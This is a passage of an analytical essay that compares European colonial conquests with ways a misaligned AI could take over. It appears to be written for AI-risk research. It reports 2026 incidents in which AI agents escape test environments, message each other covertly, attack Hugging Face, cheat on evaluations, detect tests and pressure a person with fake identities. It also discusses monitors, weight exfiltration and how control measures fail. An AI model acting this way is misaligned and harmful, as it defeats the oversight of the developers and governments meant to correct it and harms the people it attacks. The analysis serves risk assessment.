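| 1697 | 14.5 | 1.2 | 8.5% |
| 1714 | 36.2 | 3.1 | 8.5% |
| 1739 | 46.4 | 2.0 | 4.4% |
| 1757 | 77.8 | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| 1763 | 132.1 | 5.0 | 3.8% |
| 1815 | 834.3 | 31.4 | 3.8% |

Britain was also borrowing more relative to its economy. *300 years of UK public finance data*, from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, puts government debt at 22% of national output in 1700–01 and 155% just before the Napoleonic Wars.

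Founding the Bank of England didn't make government debt cheap straight away, since the average charge was as high in 1714 as in 1697. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution of 1688. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and countries that protected property less well borrowed just as cheaply. So Britain's new institutions may have done less to lower its borrowing costs than the general fall in interest rates did.

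Cheap borrowing didn't guarantee victory either. Between 1776 and 1786 Britain's debt rose from £130 million to £243 million, largely to pay for the American Revolutionary War, in which it lost the Thirteen Colonies.

It's also unclear how much of this cheap money reached India. Roy puts interest rates at about 5% in England and roughly double that in India, yet the Company raised nearly all its war finance in India at the higher rate. London's savings mattered mainly because they paid for the navy, whose warships had helped Clive recapture Calcutta.

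### Shareholders who could not take their money out

A merchant who invested in a voyage expected his money back when the ship came home. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) started on this principle in 1602 with 6.4 million guilders. As Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker explain in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (2012), its founders planned to use the sales from each fleet to equip a later one, and to close the company and return the capital after ten years.

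War ruined the plan, because forts in Asia could not be brought home and sold. By 1609 the VOC was spending more than 400,000 guilders a year on warfare there, and its sales barely covered the cost. Cornelis Matelieff, one of its commanders, wanted a permanent base in Asia under a governor-general. Shareholders who expected to leave in 1612 had no reason to pay for a base that would only be useful later, so Matelieff recommended ignoring that date.

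Isaac Lemaire, a former director, protested that this would be illegal and unfair. The directors tried to calm shareholders by offering dividends worth 162.5% of their capital, largely in spices, though the company could not afford them. In July 1612 the Estates General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, let the company cancel the liquidation. Shareholders could still sell their shares, but they could no longer withdraw their capital.

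The VOC remained short of cash. In 1613 it paid a 5% premium to investors, nearly all of them its own shareholders, for a guarantee that one fleet would bring in at least 3.2 million guilders. It could afford large-scale expansion only after it doubled its silver shipments from 1616 and so had more spices to sell. Between December 1618 and December 1621 it sent out 66 ships at a cost of almost 17 million guilders. In 1619 its governor-general, Jan Pietersz Coen, captured Jacatra on Java and built the company's Asian headquarters there, called Batavia. Two years later he seized the main nutmeg islands with extreme violence.

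*The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017) credits permanent capital with giving the Dutch a two-century lead in Asian trade. It dates the English East India Company's permanent capital to a charter of 1657. *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* disputes this date, because no copy of the charter survives and investors who subscribed that year could still withdraw. It argues from the Company's minutes that a contract locked the capital in from March 1665. The capital became permanent in practice in 1698, when the Company lent all of its share capital to the Crown.

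The rivalry between the Dutch and English East India Companies is evidence against the view that capital decides who builds an empire. The Dutch company had permanent capital about half a century before the English one, yet the English took Bengal. When the Dutch sent troops there from Batavia in 1759, the English company beat them near Chinsurah.

The Dutch VOC needed permanent capital because it was already fighting. Gelderblom and his co-authors describe the company's structure as a series of repairs to a flawed design, most of them responses to the cost of war. Permanent capital then let the VOC fight on a larger scale.

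### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, starts with capability. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Asia and the Middle East used it expertly, but by the eighteenth century Europeans dominated the technology. Hoffman attributes this to the form that competition between European states took, which he compares to a tournament in which the winner takes everything. He argues that competition alone, which historians often give as the explanation, can't explain why Europeans took the technology further than anyone else.

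In the simplest version of his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, such as a province or a trade route. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army and a way of funding it. He then chooses an amount of military effort, z, and each unit costs him c. This cost includes the political difficulty of taxing people who might rebel. His chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler expects to gain

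P·z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂) − c₁·z₁ − b

Each ruler adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. If Z is the total effort, this happens for the first ruler when P·z₂ ÷ Z² = c₁, and for the second when P·z₁ ÷ Z² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives

Z = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Total effort therefore rises with the value of the prize and falls with the cost of raising resources. The first ruler's chance of winning is c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂), so the ruler who can raise resources at lower cost is more likely to win.

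Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers pay 5 per unit of effort. Total effort is 100 ÷ 10 = 10, or 5 units each. Each ruler has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so both fight. If the second ruler had to pay 15 per unit, he would win only a quarter of the time and lose 3.75 on average, so he would stay out and the first ruler would take the prize without a fight.

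Weapons improve in this model because armies learn by using them. Hoffman treats each unit of effort as a draw from a range of possible improvements, and the best draw sets the standard for the next war. If the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 10 will average about 91 and the best of 2 about 67. A ruler whose neighbours are too weak to challenge him makes no effort, so he gets no draws and stops learning, however rich he is.

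Hoffman argues that western Europe met the conditions for the tournament because its rulers fought constantly over valuable prizes, could raise money at broadly similar cost, and relied on gunpowder weapons that they could copy from one another. China usually had one dominant state, and its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were less useful.

Hoffman estimates in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. They conquered much of that after 1800, when they also had factories and steamships, so the figure exaggerates what the tournament alone achieved.

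### Spending first, then the edge

In Hoffman's model, military advantage comes from spending, so money and military capability aren't rival explanations. Rulers tax and borrow to pay for wars, the wars improve their weapons, and the weapons help them take territory overseas. American silver or Bengal's taxes could then pay for more fighting. Sytsma's model has a similar loop, in which a leader improves its AI by using it at scale.

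Contestants in the tournament gain an advantage mainly over everyone outside it, because they fight in the same wars and copy one another. France and Spain spent fortunes on war and stayed roughly matched, while the peoples of the Americas faced the resulting military methods without having had a chance to copy them.

AI developers are in a contest of this kind, since each spends heavily in the hope of winning a prize and learns from the others' methods. But rulers owned the cannons they paid for, and the cannons had no goals. A misaligned AI could gain an edge paid for with capital that humans had accumulated, without first earning any itself. This makes a DSA easier to imagine than if the AI had to finance its own research.

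The model fits some conquests poorly. *Myths of military revolution* argues that Europe's overseas expeditions did not use the armies and tactics of its wars at home, and the horses and steel that mattered so much in Mexico were much older than the gunpowder tournament.

India is a difficult case for a different reason. Roy points out that Indian rulers hired many European officers and made iron cannon under European supervision. By the late eighteenth century, these rulers and the East India Company had similar knowledge of warfare, but the Company was winning the most important battles.

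The Company's finances had strengthened while those of the Indian states had weakened. By Roy's estimates, the revenue of India's independent and dependent states fell from £38 million around 1707 to between £14 million and £21 million in 1800. British revenue in India rose from £3 million in 1764 to £13 million in 1818. In the 1760s the Peshwa was already spending about a third of his net income on debt service. The Company's debt service fell from nearly 20% of revenue to 12% in the decade of its last war against the Marathas.

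Hoffman's equations help to explain why this was decisive. A ruler who pays his commanders with tax rights makes his next war more expensive, so his c rises each time he fights. With the prize and fixed cost in the example above, the weaker ruler should give up once his costs are a little over twice his rival's. Nobody has measured these costs for the Company and the Peshwa, but it seems clear that the Peshwa's rose relative to the Company's.

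In India, then, capability mattered most when the Company took its first province, and capital mattered more after that.

### Ventures that failed

A search for conquerors mostly finds those who succeeded, so four European failures and disappointments in Asia are a useful check, though they are not a random sample either.

In 1686 the English East India Company sent warships and several hundred soldiers to force better terms from the Mughals. The Mughals drove it out of its posts in Bengal, and a fleet in their service besieged Bombay. In 1690 the Company had to ask Aurangzeb for pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. If the 1665 date is right, the Company already had capital that investors could not withdraw, which is supposedly one of the things needed to build an empire. But it had no important Indian ally, and the Mughals could still concentrate their forces.

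The VOC lost Taiwan in 1662, after 38 years there. Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander who needed a base for his war against the Qing dynasty, landed in 1661 with about 25,000 men. Many of the local villages that had submitted to the Dutch went over to him. The Dutch had a real technical advantage, since Fort Zeelandia held out for nine months with a garrison well under a tenth the size of his army. But a relief fleet from Batavia couldn't break the siege, and the VOC had to surrender even though it was the richest trading company in Asia.

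At Colachel in 1741, the south Indian kingdom of Travancore defeated a Dutch force that had landed to protect the VOC's pepper trade. The Dutch had allies among neighbouring rulers, so local partners weren't enough on their own. Travancore captured an officer named Eustachius De Lannoy, who spent decades training its army along European lines and so gave the kingdom much of the Dutch advantage.

Japan controlled the VOC without needing to fight it. From 1641 the Tokugawa shoguns, who had united the country under one military government, confined Dutch traders to Dejima, an artificial island about 120 metres long in Nagasaki harbour. Officials controlled who crossed the bridge to the city, and the head of the trading post travelled regularly to the shogun's court to pay his respects. The Dutch accepted these terms for two centuries because the trade was worth having. Their trade never gave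 them political power, because they had no land, soldiers or Japanese dependants beyond the port.

Japan's policy also caused it to fall behind militarily, as Hoffman's model predicts. Peace at home ended the fighting that had made Japanese gunners some of the best in the world. When American steamships arrived in 1853, Japan had nothing to match them.

The table compares these cases with the conquests. The years run from the first landing or settlement to secure control, except where noted.

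| Case | Initial edge | Resources | Local partners | Years to control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519 | Large | About 500 men, later reinforcements | Tens of thousands of allied soldiers | 2 | Conquest |
| Peru, 1532 | Large | 168 men, later reinforcements | Inca factions | 1 for the capital, 40 for the rest | Conquest |
| Indian Ocean ports, from 1498 | Strong at sea, small on land | About 1,000 soldiers and a king's support | Some rulers and merchants | 17 | A string of ports |
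| Batavia and the nutmeg islands | Strong at sea | VOC capital and large fleets | Few, but rivalry between Javanese rulers | 17 to 19 from the VOC's founding | Control of a port and small islands |
| Bengal, from 1690 | Strong at sea, temporary on land | Company capital, navy, Indian credit | Bankers and a rival commander | 75 | Control of the province, later most of India |
| Mughal war, 1686–90 | Strong at sea only | Warships and several hundred soldiers | None of importance | Never | Defeat and a fine |
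| Taiwan, 1624–62 | Forts and ships | VOC capital and fleets | Villages that changed sides | Gradual control of the coast | Expulsion after 38 years |
| Travancore, 1741 | Small | VOC troops from Ceylon | Neighbouring rulers | Never | Defeat |
| Japan, 1641–1850s | Strong at sea | VOC capital and fleets | None with political power | Never | Trade on Japanese terms |

Starting resources predict very little. Pizarro had less than any of the companies and took the most land per man. A large advantage is associated with fast conquest. When the advantage was small or existed only at sea, success took at least seventeen years, if it came at all.

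Local partners or divided opponents helped in every successful case. The nutmeg islands come closest to an exception, but they had only about 15,000 people, so a large fleet could overwhelm them. The English Company lost to a united Mughal Empire in 1690 and won in a divided Bengal in 1757. Its weapons had improved by then, which may explain part of the difference, but its opponents had changed at least as much.

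Capital seems to have bought the ability to lose and try again. Cortés survived his defeat in 1520 because the Tlaxcalans sheltered him, which was luck he couldn't have bought. The East India Company recovered from its defeat in 1690 and from the loss of Calcutta because it had other ports, more ships and permanent capital that investors couldn't withdraw. That capital kept it in India until an opportunity came.

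### How an AI would differ from a conqueror

An AI would differ from the conquistadors and the companies in at least six ways. They don't all point to the same route.

Copying is the most obvious difference. Anyone with enough chips can run another copy of a trained model, whereas Cortés could not duplicate his horses and every new Company official took months to reach Bengal. Copies may also share their goals, which would spare an AI the civil wars of the Spaniards in Peru and the private trading of the Company's employees. Copies working in many different firms could all work towards the same goal. However, rivals can steal or imitate the model, which makes it harder for one system to stay far ahead. Copying therefore favours accumulation, though the number of available chips limits how many copies can run.

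Speed favours a decisive advantage, at least by digital means. Under Hoffman's model, an AI that runs many experiments a day has many more chances to discover an improvement than an army that fights every few years. It could also act on a discovery before officials had time to meet. Economic accumulation would speed up less, because buying land, building factories and winning customers' trust depend more on people and machines, which won't accelerate as much. But if the AI's rivals had comparable systems, speed would also shorten its lead, as Kokotajlo later recognised.

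The two trading companies had a legal standing that no AI has today. They owned property and borrowed in their own names, and the Mughal emperor could grant the English Company the right to collect taxes. An AI needs a human owner or a legal device such as Bayern's company without members. This makes accumulation harder but doesn't hinder a system that can win by force. An AI's owners can stop the business as long as they can withdraw their money. The VOC's shareholders lost that right in 1612, and *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* stresses that the state overruled them. This history suggests watching for a law or contract that would take the same right from an AI's owners.

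An AI's dependence on human labour favours accumulation over force, because a business can pay the people it needs, whereas an AI that attacked them would lose the electricians it relies on. This dependence may not prevent a takeover, even though people could refuse to work for the AI. The East India Company depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and bankers throughout its existence, and it hired them one at a time, each with his own reasons to accept. When many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857, a century after Plassey, they lost. Force would become more practical for an AI once robots could do the repairs.

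The empire builders also had support from their home states. Albuquerque had the backing of his king, Cortés got reinforcements from Spanish ports, and the Company could call on the British navy. An AI acting against everyone would have no such reserve, so it might not get a second chance after a failed attack. That favours accumulation, because an AI that lost a contract could carry on. Hidden copies on other computers might substitute for a home state, provided that nobody found and deleted them.

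A home state also restrains its agents abroad. Parliament was slow and greedy, but it eventually recalled governors and took over the Company. A misaligned AI would have no equivalent authority over it, which makes either kind of victory worse for the people who lose. But if a government backed the AI against its rivals, the AI would have supplies, protection and officials who could in principle restrain it, for as long as they controlled it.

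Defenders today also know how earlier conquests went, although the AI will have read the same histories. The Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs, whereas Japan's rulers were suspicious of foreigners partly because they knew Spain had taken the Philippines. Such knowledge is more useful against an open attack, which governments can at least try to unite against once they recognise it, than against gradual accumulation. Mir Qasim understood exactly what the Company was doing in Bengal, but by then he couldn't stop it. A modern official may know the Company's history in detail and still have no idea which of fifty software suppliers resembles it.

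## How much warning each route gives

People usually expect the slow route to give more warning because they would have decades to notice an AI that needs that long to entrench itself, but no time to notice one that disables every army overnight. On the slow route, an official who has to work out which of fifty suppliers is dangerous may at least have years to do it.

But a long takeover doesn't necessarily leave people long to stop it. A sign has to appear, somebody has to recognise what it means, the people with authority have to agree, and their response has to take effect:

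time to spare = warning time − time to recognise the sign − time to agree on it − time to respond

Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign and the point of no return. If it is negative, the sign comes after that point and people act too late. The figures below are invented.

| | Sudden takeover | Slow takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 12 months | 15 years |
| Time to recognise the sign | 1 month | 7 years |
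| Time to agree on it | 3 months | 5 years |
| Time to respond | 6 months | 4 years |
| Time to spare | 2 months | −1 year |

In this example the slow takeover gives fifteen times as much warning, and people still fail to stop it. Other figures would reverse the result, so the actual length of each delay matters. The events of 2026 provide some evidence, most of it about the fast route.

### Tests that models outgrow

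Before an AI had a DSA, people would probably see high scores on capability tests, AI systems doing much of the research that improves AI, and AI systems taking unauthorised actions. These signs would show that a takeover was becoming possible, but not that one was in progress.

The best-known capability test comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting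 harder to measure.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have more than tripled in the six and a half months between METR's notice and its update.

Adding longer tasks to a test keeps it useful only for a while. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks ten times as long add about a year, because a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings. Timing human experts on months-long tasks would also take months. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate each model, and it doesn't evaluate every release.

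Models can also make the measurement unreliable by cheating. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

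METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that can detect a test can behave well until it ends, so a good result doesn't show how the model will behave afterwards. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Tests before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior, and METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

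### Models that outsiders have not seen

Tests of public models can also come too late, because AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, but had not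 reached AL5 in any area.

An increase of that size in six months is a clear warning sign if the measurement is sound. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI systems to evaluate AI's work is risky. One of those evaluators might be a misaligned model with a reason to understate its role.

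METR also spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Its main conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the gains to models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

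Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean governments have to take METR's word for a finding that might require them to act.

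Even a numerical threshold did not produce agreement. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

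METR (2026) had also faulted Anthropic's reasoning in May, judging that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey.

Other researchers read the evidence on AI progress differently. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data about work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the famous charts imply, and that the gap is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

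These findings are compatible with METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks. Breaking into a computer is a better-specified task than choosing a research direction, so AI might become capable of dangerous sabotage well before it has good judgement. But a government can cite Naam if it prefers to wait, or METR if it prefers to act. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

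### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is the best-documented case of how long people take to recognize and respond to such an incident. The dates below come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* and the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

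| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training misuses one of OpenAI's internal systems |
| Following days | Agents start leaving messages for one another there |
| 26 May | Agents gain indirect access to the internet |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI deletes their messages and repairs the fault |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to communicate |
| 9–13 July | Agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
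| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The first sign came two months before the attack. OpenAI had a second chance on 4 July, when the outage drew its attention to the agents' activity, but it fixed the immediate problem and the agents were communicating again within four days. It recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack 73 days after the first sign and a week after the attack had ended. It found out partly by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

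Hugging Face recognised much faster that AI was behind the attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report, describes how the number of simultaneous attempts and their unusual pattern revealed the agents. But when the company tried to analyse the attack with closed AI models, safety restrictions meant to prevent misuse blocked the work, which slowed its response and forced it to switch to an open model.

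OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. An AI that was instead seeking power would have had more reason to avoid causing an outage, so the two months of warning in this case may be more than a deliberate takeover attempt would give.

The public usually had to wait longer to hear about other incidents, as the Associated Press's dates show.

| Incident | Date | Public disclosure | Delay |
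|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September, by the prime minister | 98 days |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October, by Anthropic | 83 days |
| AI agents try to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September, by the research lab Transluce | 123 and 111 days |
| Google model hacks three companies during a test | May | 18 September, by Google after a newspaper's inquiry | About four months |

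In the Australian case, the portal held aggregate data about health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. It is unclear for how many of the 98 days OpenAI knew about the breach without disclosing it. Either way, a government can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about.

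The Hugging Face attack became public much sooner, probably because the victim had a security team that noticed it and chose to publish. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation.

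Faster detection doesn't guarantee a fast response. According to the same lawsuit, OpenAI detected another agent's escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person who stood in its way. Anthropic found it very difficult to make the model give up, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

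People can't watch everything that agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, according to Mint, and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week but passed only about 50 to a human. If the monitors misclassify serious cases, people may never see the first warning sign.

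### What accumulation would look like

An AI gathering power through business would not need to break into anything. The signs would be assets under its control, organisations that could not manage without it, and lobbying on its behalf. Existing records only partly cover each of these.

| Sign | What records usually cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Assets under AI control | The legal owner | Who makes the decisions |
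| Dependence | How much work people delegate to some AI systems | How hard those systems would be to replace |
| Lobbying | In many countries, the client and the money spent | Whether an AI chose the cause |

Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, comes closest to a regular measure of dependence. In its first edition, 43% of use was automation, where the AI performs a task directly, and 57% was collaboration with a person (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). In a later edition, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated (eWeek, *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*). The two figures can't show a trend because the second covers only businesses, which delegate more than consumers do. Anthropic (2026) has since added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude.

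The amount of work an organisation delegates to AI doesn't show how much it depends on AI. A shop that lets an AI write all its advertisements could quickly go back to a human copywriter, whereas a tax office that uses AI for a tenth of its work might be unable to function without it if that tenth included the only remaining record of who had paid. Measuring dependence would require finding out how long each organisation would need to replace its AI and what would stop working in the meantime.

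Misaligned accumulation would be harder to recognise than mere dependence. An AI's purchase of a warehouse looks the same whether the AI's goal is to serve its owner or to outlast him. Investigators would need evidence about the AI's goals, so a model's ability to detect tests is a problem on the slow route too. Hugging Face had reason to investigate because it could see that someone was attacking it, but a satisfied customer would have no such reason.

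AI's share of wealth may also be too small to attract attention in the early stages. In the earlier example, where the odds double every year, an economist who became concerned when AI controlled 1% of all wealth would have missed more than half of the time it takes for that share to grow from 0.01% to 25%.

### Signs that everyone can see

People may recognise the warning signs and still do nothing. Bengal's rulers could see that the East India Company had a fort and was abusing its trading privileges, but they also wanted its silver.

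Suppose 1,000 public bodies each consider giving a job to the same AI. Each contract would save £10 million a year and raise the chance of an irreversible takeover by 0.01 percentage points. Together they would save £10 billion a year and add ten percentage points to the risk. Few governments would knowingly accept that trade-off, but nobody has to decide on all the contracts together. The head of each body sees a large saving in her own budget and a tiny, disputed risk that everyone shares. If she refuses, she loses the saving and the other 999 contracts still go ahead.

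A threshold could turn these small decisions into one large one. For example, governments might agree to stop and review the situation once a single AI handled a fifth of a country's payroll. No agreed figure exists for accumulation, and any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, since 19% and 21% are not meaningfully different. Anthropic's experience with a factor of two suggests that people would argue about the measurement just when the threshold began to matter. By then, the AI's customers and suppliers would also have a strong interest in raising the threshold.

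The slow route therefore probably gives a longer warning, but people are likely to waste more of it. The fast route has clearer signs and at least some thresholds, though much of the evidence is inside companies. How much time it leaves depends heavily on whether AI research speeds up gradually beforehand. In an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that thezvi quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. Anthropic published its index in September 2026, so on this forecast the public would have had about fifteen months' notice, which is less time than many legislatures take to pass a law.

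### Whether small disasters prompt action

One hopeful view is that AI will cause limited disasters before it can cause an unlimited one, and that the limited ones will frighten people into acting. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

Events in the second half of 2026 offer some support for this. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and in September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. Its researchers spent 77% more time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth was much faster after July. The heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown, and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. California sued about four months after the attack. No one had to die to prompt these steps, few of which would have seemed likely at the start of the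 year.

But the effect on development may have been brief. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of the next Astra model to 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have solved the problem in that time, which would mean the pause worked, but an outsider can't easily tell. Incidents also continued. The escape on 20 September came after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about agents that probed its website in October, during another organisation's alignment evaluation.

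Political leaders did not agree on what the incidents meant either. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Critics quoted by the Associated Press blamed many of the incidents on lax security at AI companies, a problem that calls for better security rather than slower development. Lax security and more capable AI could both have contributed, since a more capable agent finds more of the gaps that lax security leaves.

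Limited disasters also can't warn people about every kind of AI, because they mostly reveal systems too clumsy or too indifferent to hide what they are doing. Companies can then train their models until the visible incidents stop, without knowing whether the models have become safer or just better at hiding what they do. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warned before any of these incidents that waiting until AI risks are well understood could mean waiting until the risk of catastrophe is too high.

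The record of 2026 partly supports the hopeful view. Visible incidents with an identifiable victim can change what companies do within weeks, though it is too early to say whether the changes will last. Gradual economic accumulation may never produce such an incident. If an AI-run payroll failed for three days, employers would demand a more reliable service, and the quickest way to get one might be to buy a newer AI.

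## Where each route can be interrupted

On the gradual route, many people have a chance to stop an AI before it runs a country's payroll. Legislators can bar it from managing a company, a bank can ask who controls its account, and employers can keep a few clerks practiced at the work. On the fast route, a single AI company has most of the chances to stop the system, and they end before the system acts openly.

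### Before a decisive lead

| Lever | Who holds it | When it stops working | Main cost | In place by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | AI companies | Once a copy runs outside their control | Slower, less convenient research | Partly |
| Limits on training and internal use | AI companies, and governments if they legislate | Once the AI can get round the limits, or a less careful rival takes the lead | Lost time and revenue | Short, voluntary pauses |
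| Outside evaluators | AI companies, which grant the access | Once models can reliably hide their goals | Exposure of trade secrets | Mostly voluntary |
| Agreements between states | Governments | Once dangerous training no longer needs visible data centres | Slower growth, intrusive inspections | No binding limit on capability |

A developer can switch off an AI only while the developer controls every copy, so weight security has to prevent both theft and escape by the AI itself. A simple measure is to cap how fast data can leave the data centre. A full copy of a model with one terabyte of weights could leave in less than twelve days at one megabyte per second, but would need more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. Ten kilobytes is less than 2,000 words of text, so a cap this low might suit a research model but not one that serves millions of customers. A cap also doesn't stop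 an AI that stays in the data centre and acts through people who follow its advice.

A developer that doesn't trust a model can stop training or using it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A second pause in September covered reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and the company's own use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments during those eleven days. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access and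 resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI itself decided what to stop, which repairs were enough and when to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's announcement of the restart to 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI replied that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The escape tests also relied on agents to report what they found, and a misaligned agent that discovered a way out would have a reason not to report it.

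OpenAI lost little ground by pausing for eleven days. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 7% in eleven days and tenfold in a year. A company that paused alone for a year would fall far behind, so long pauses are unlikely unless rivals pause too.

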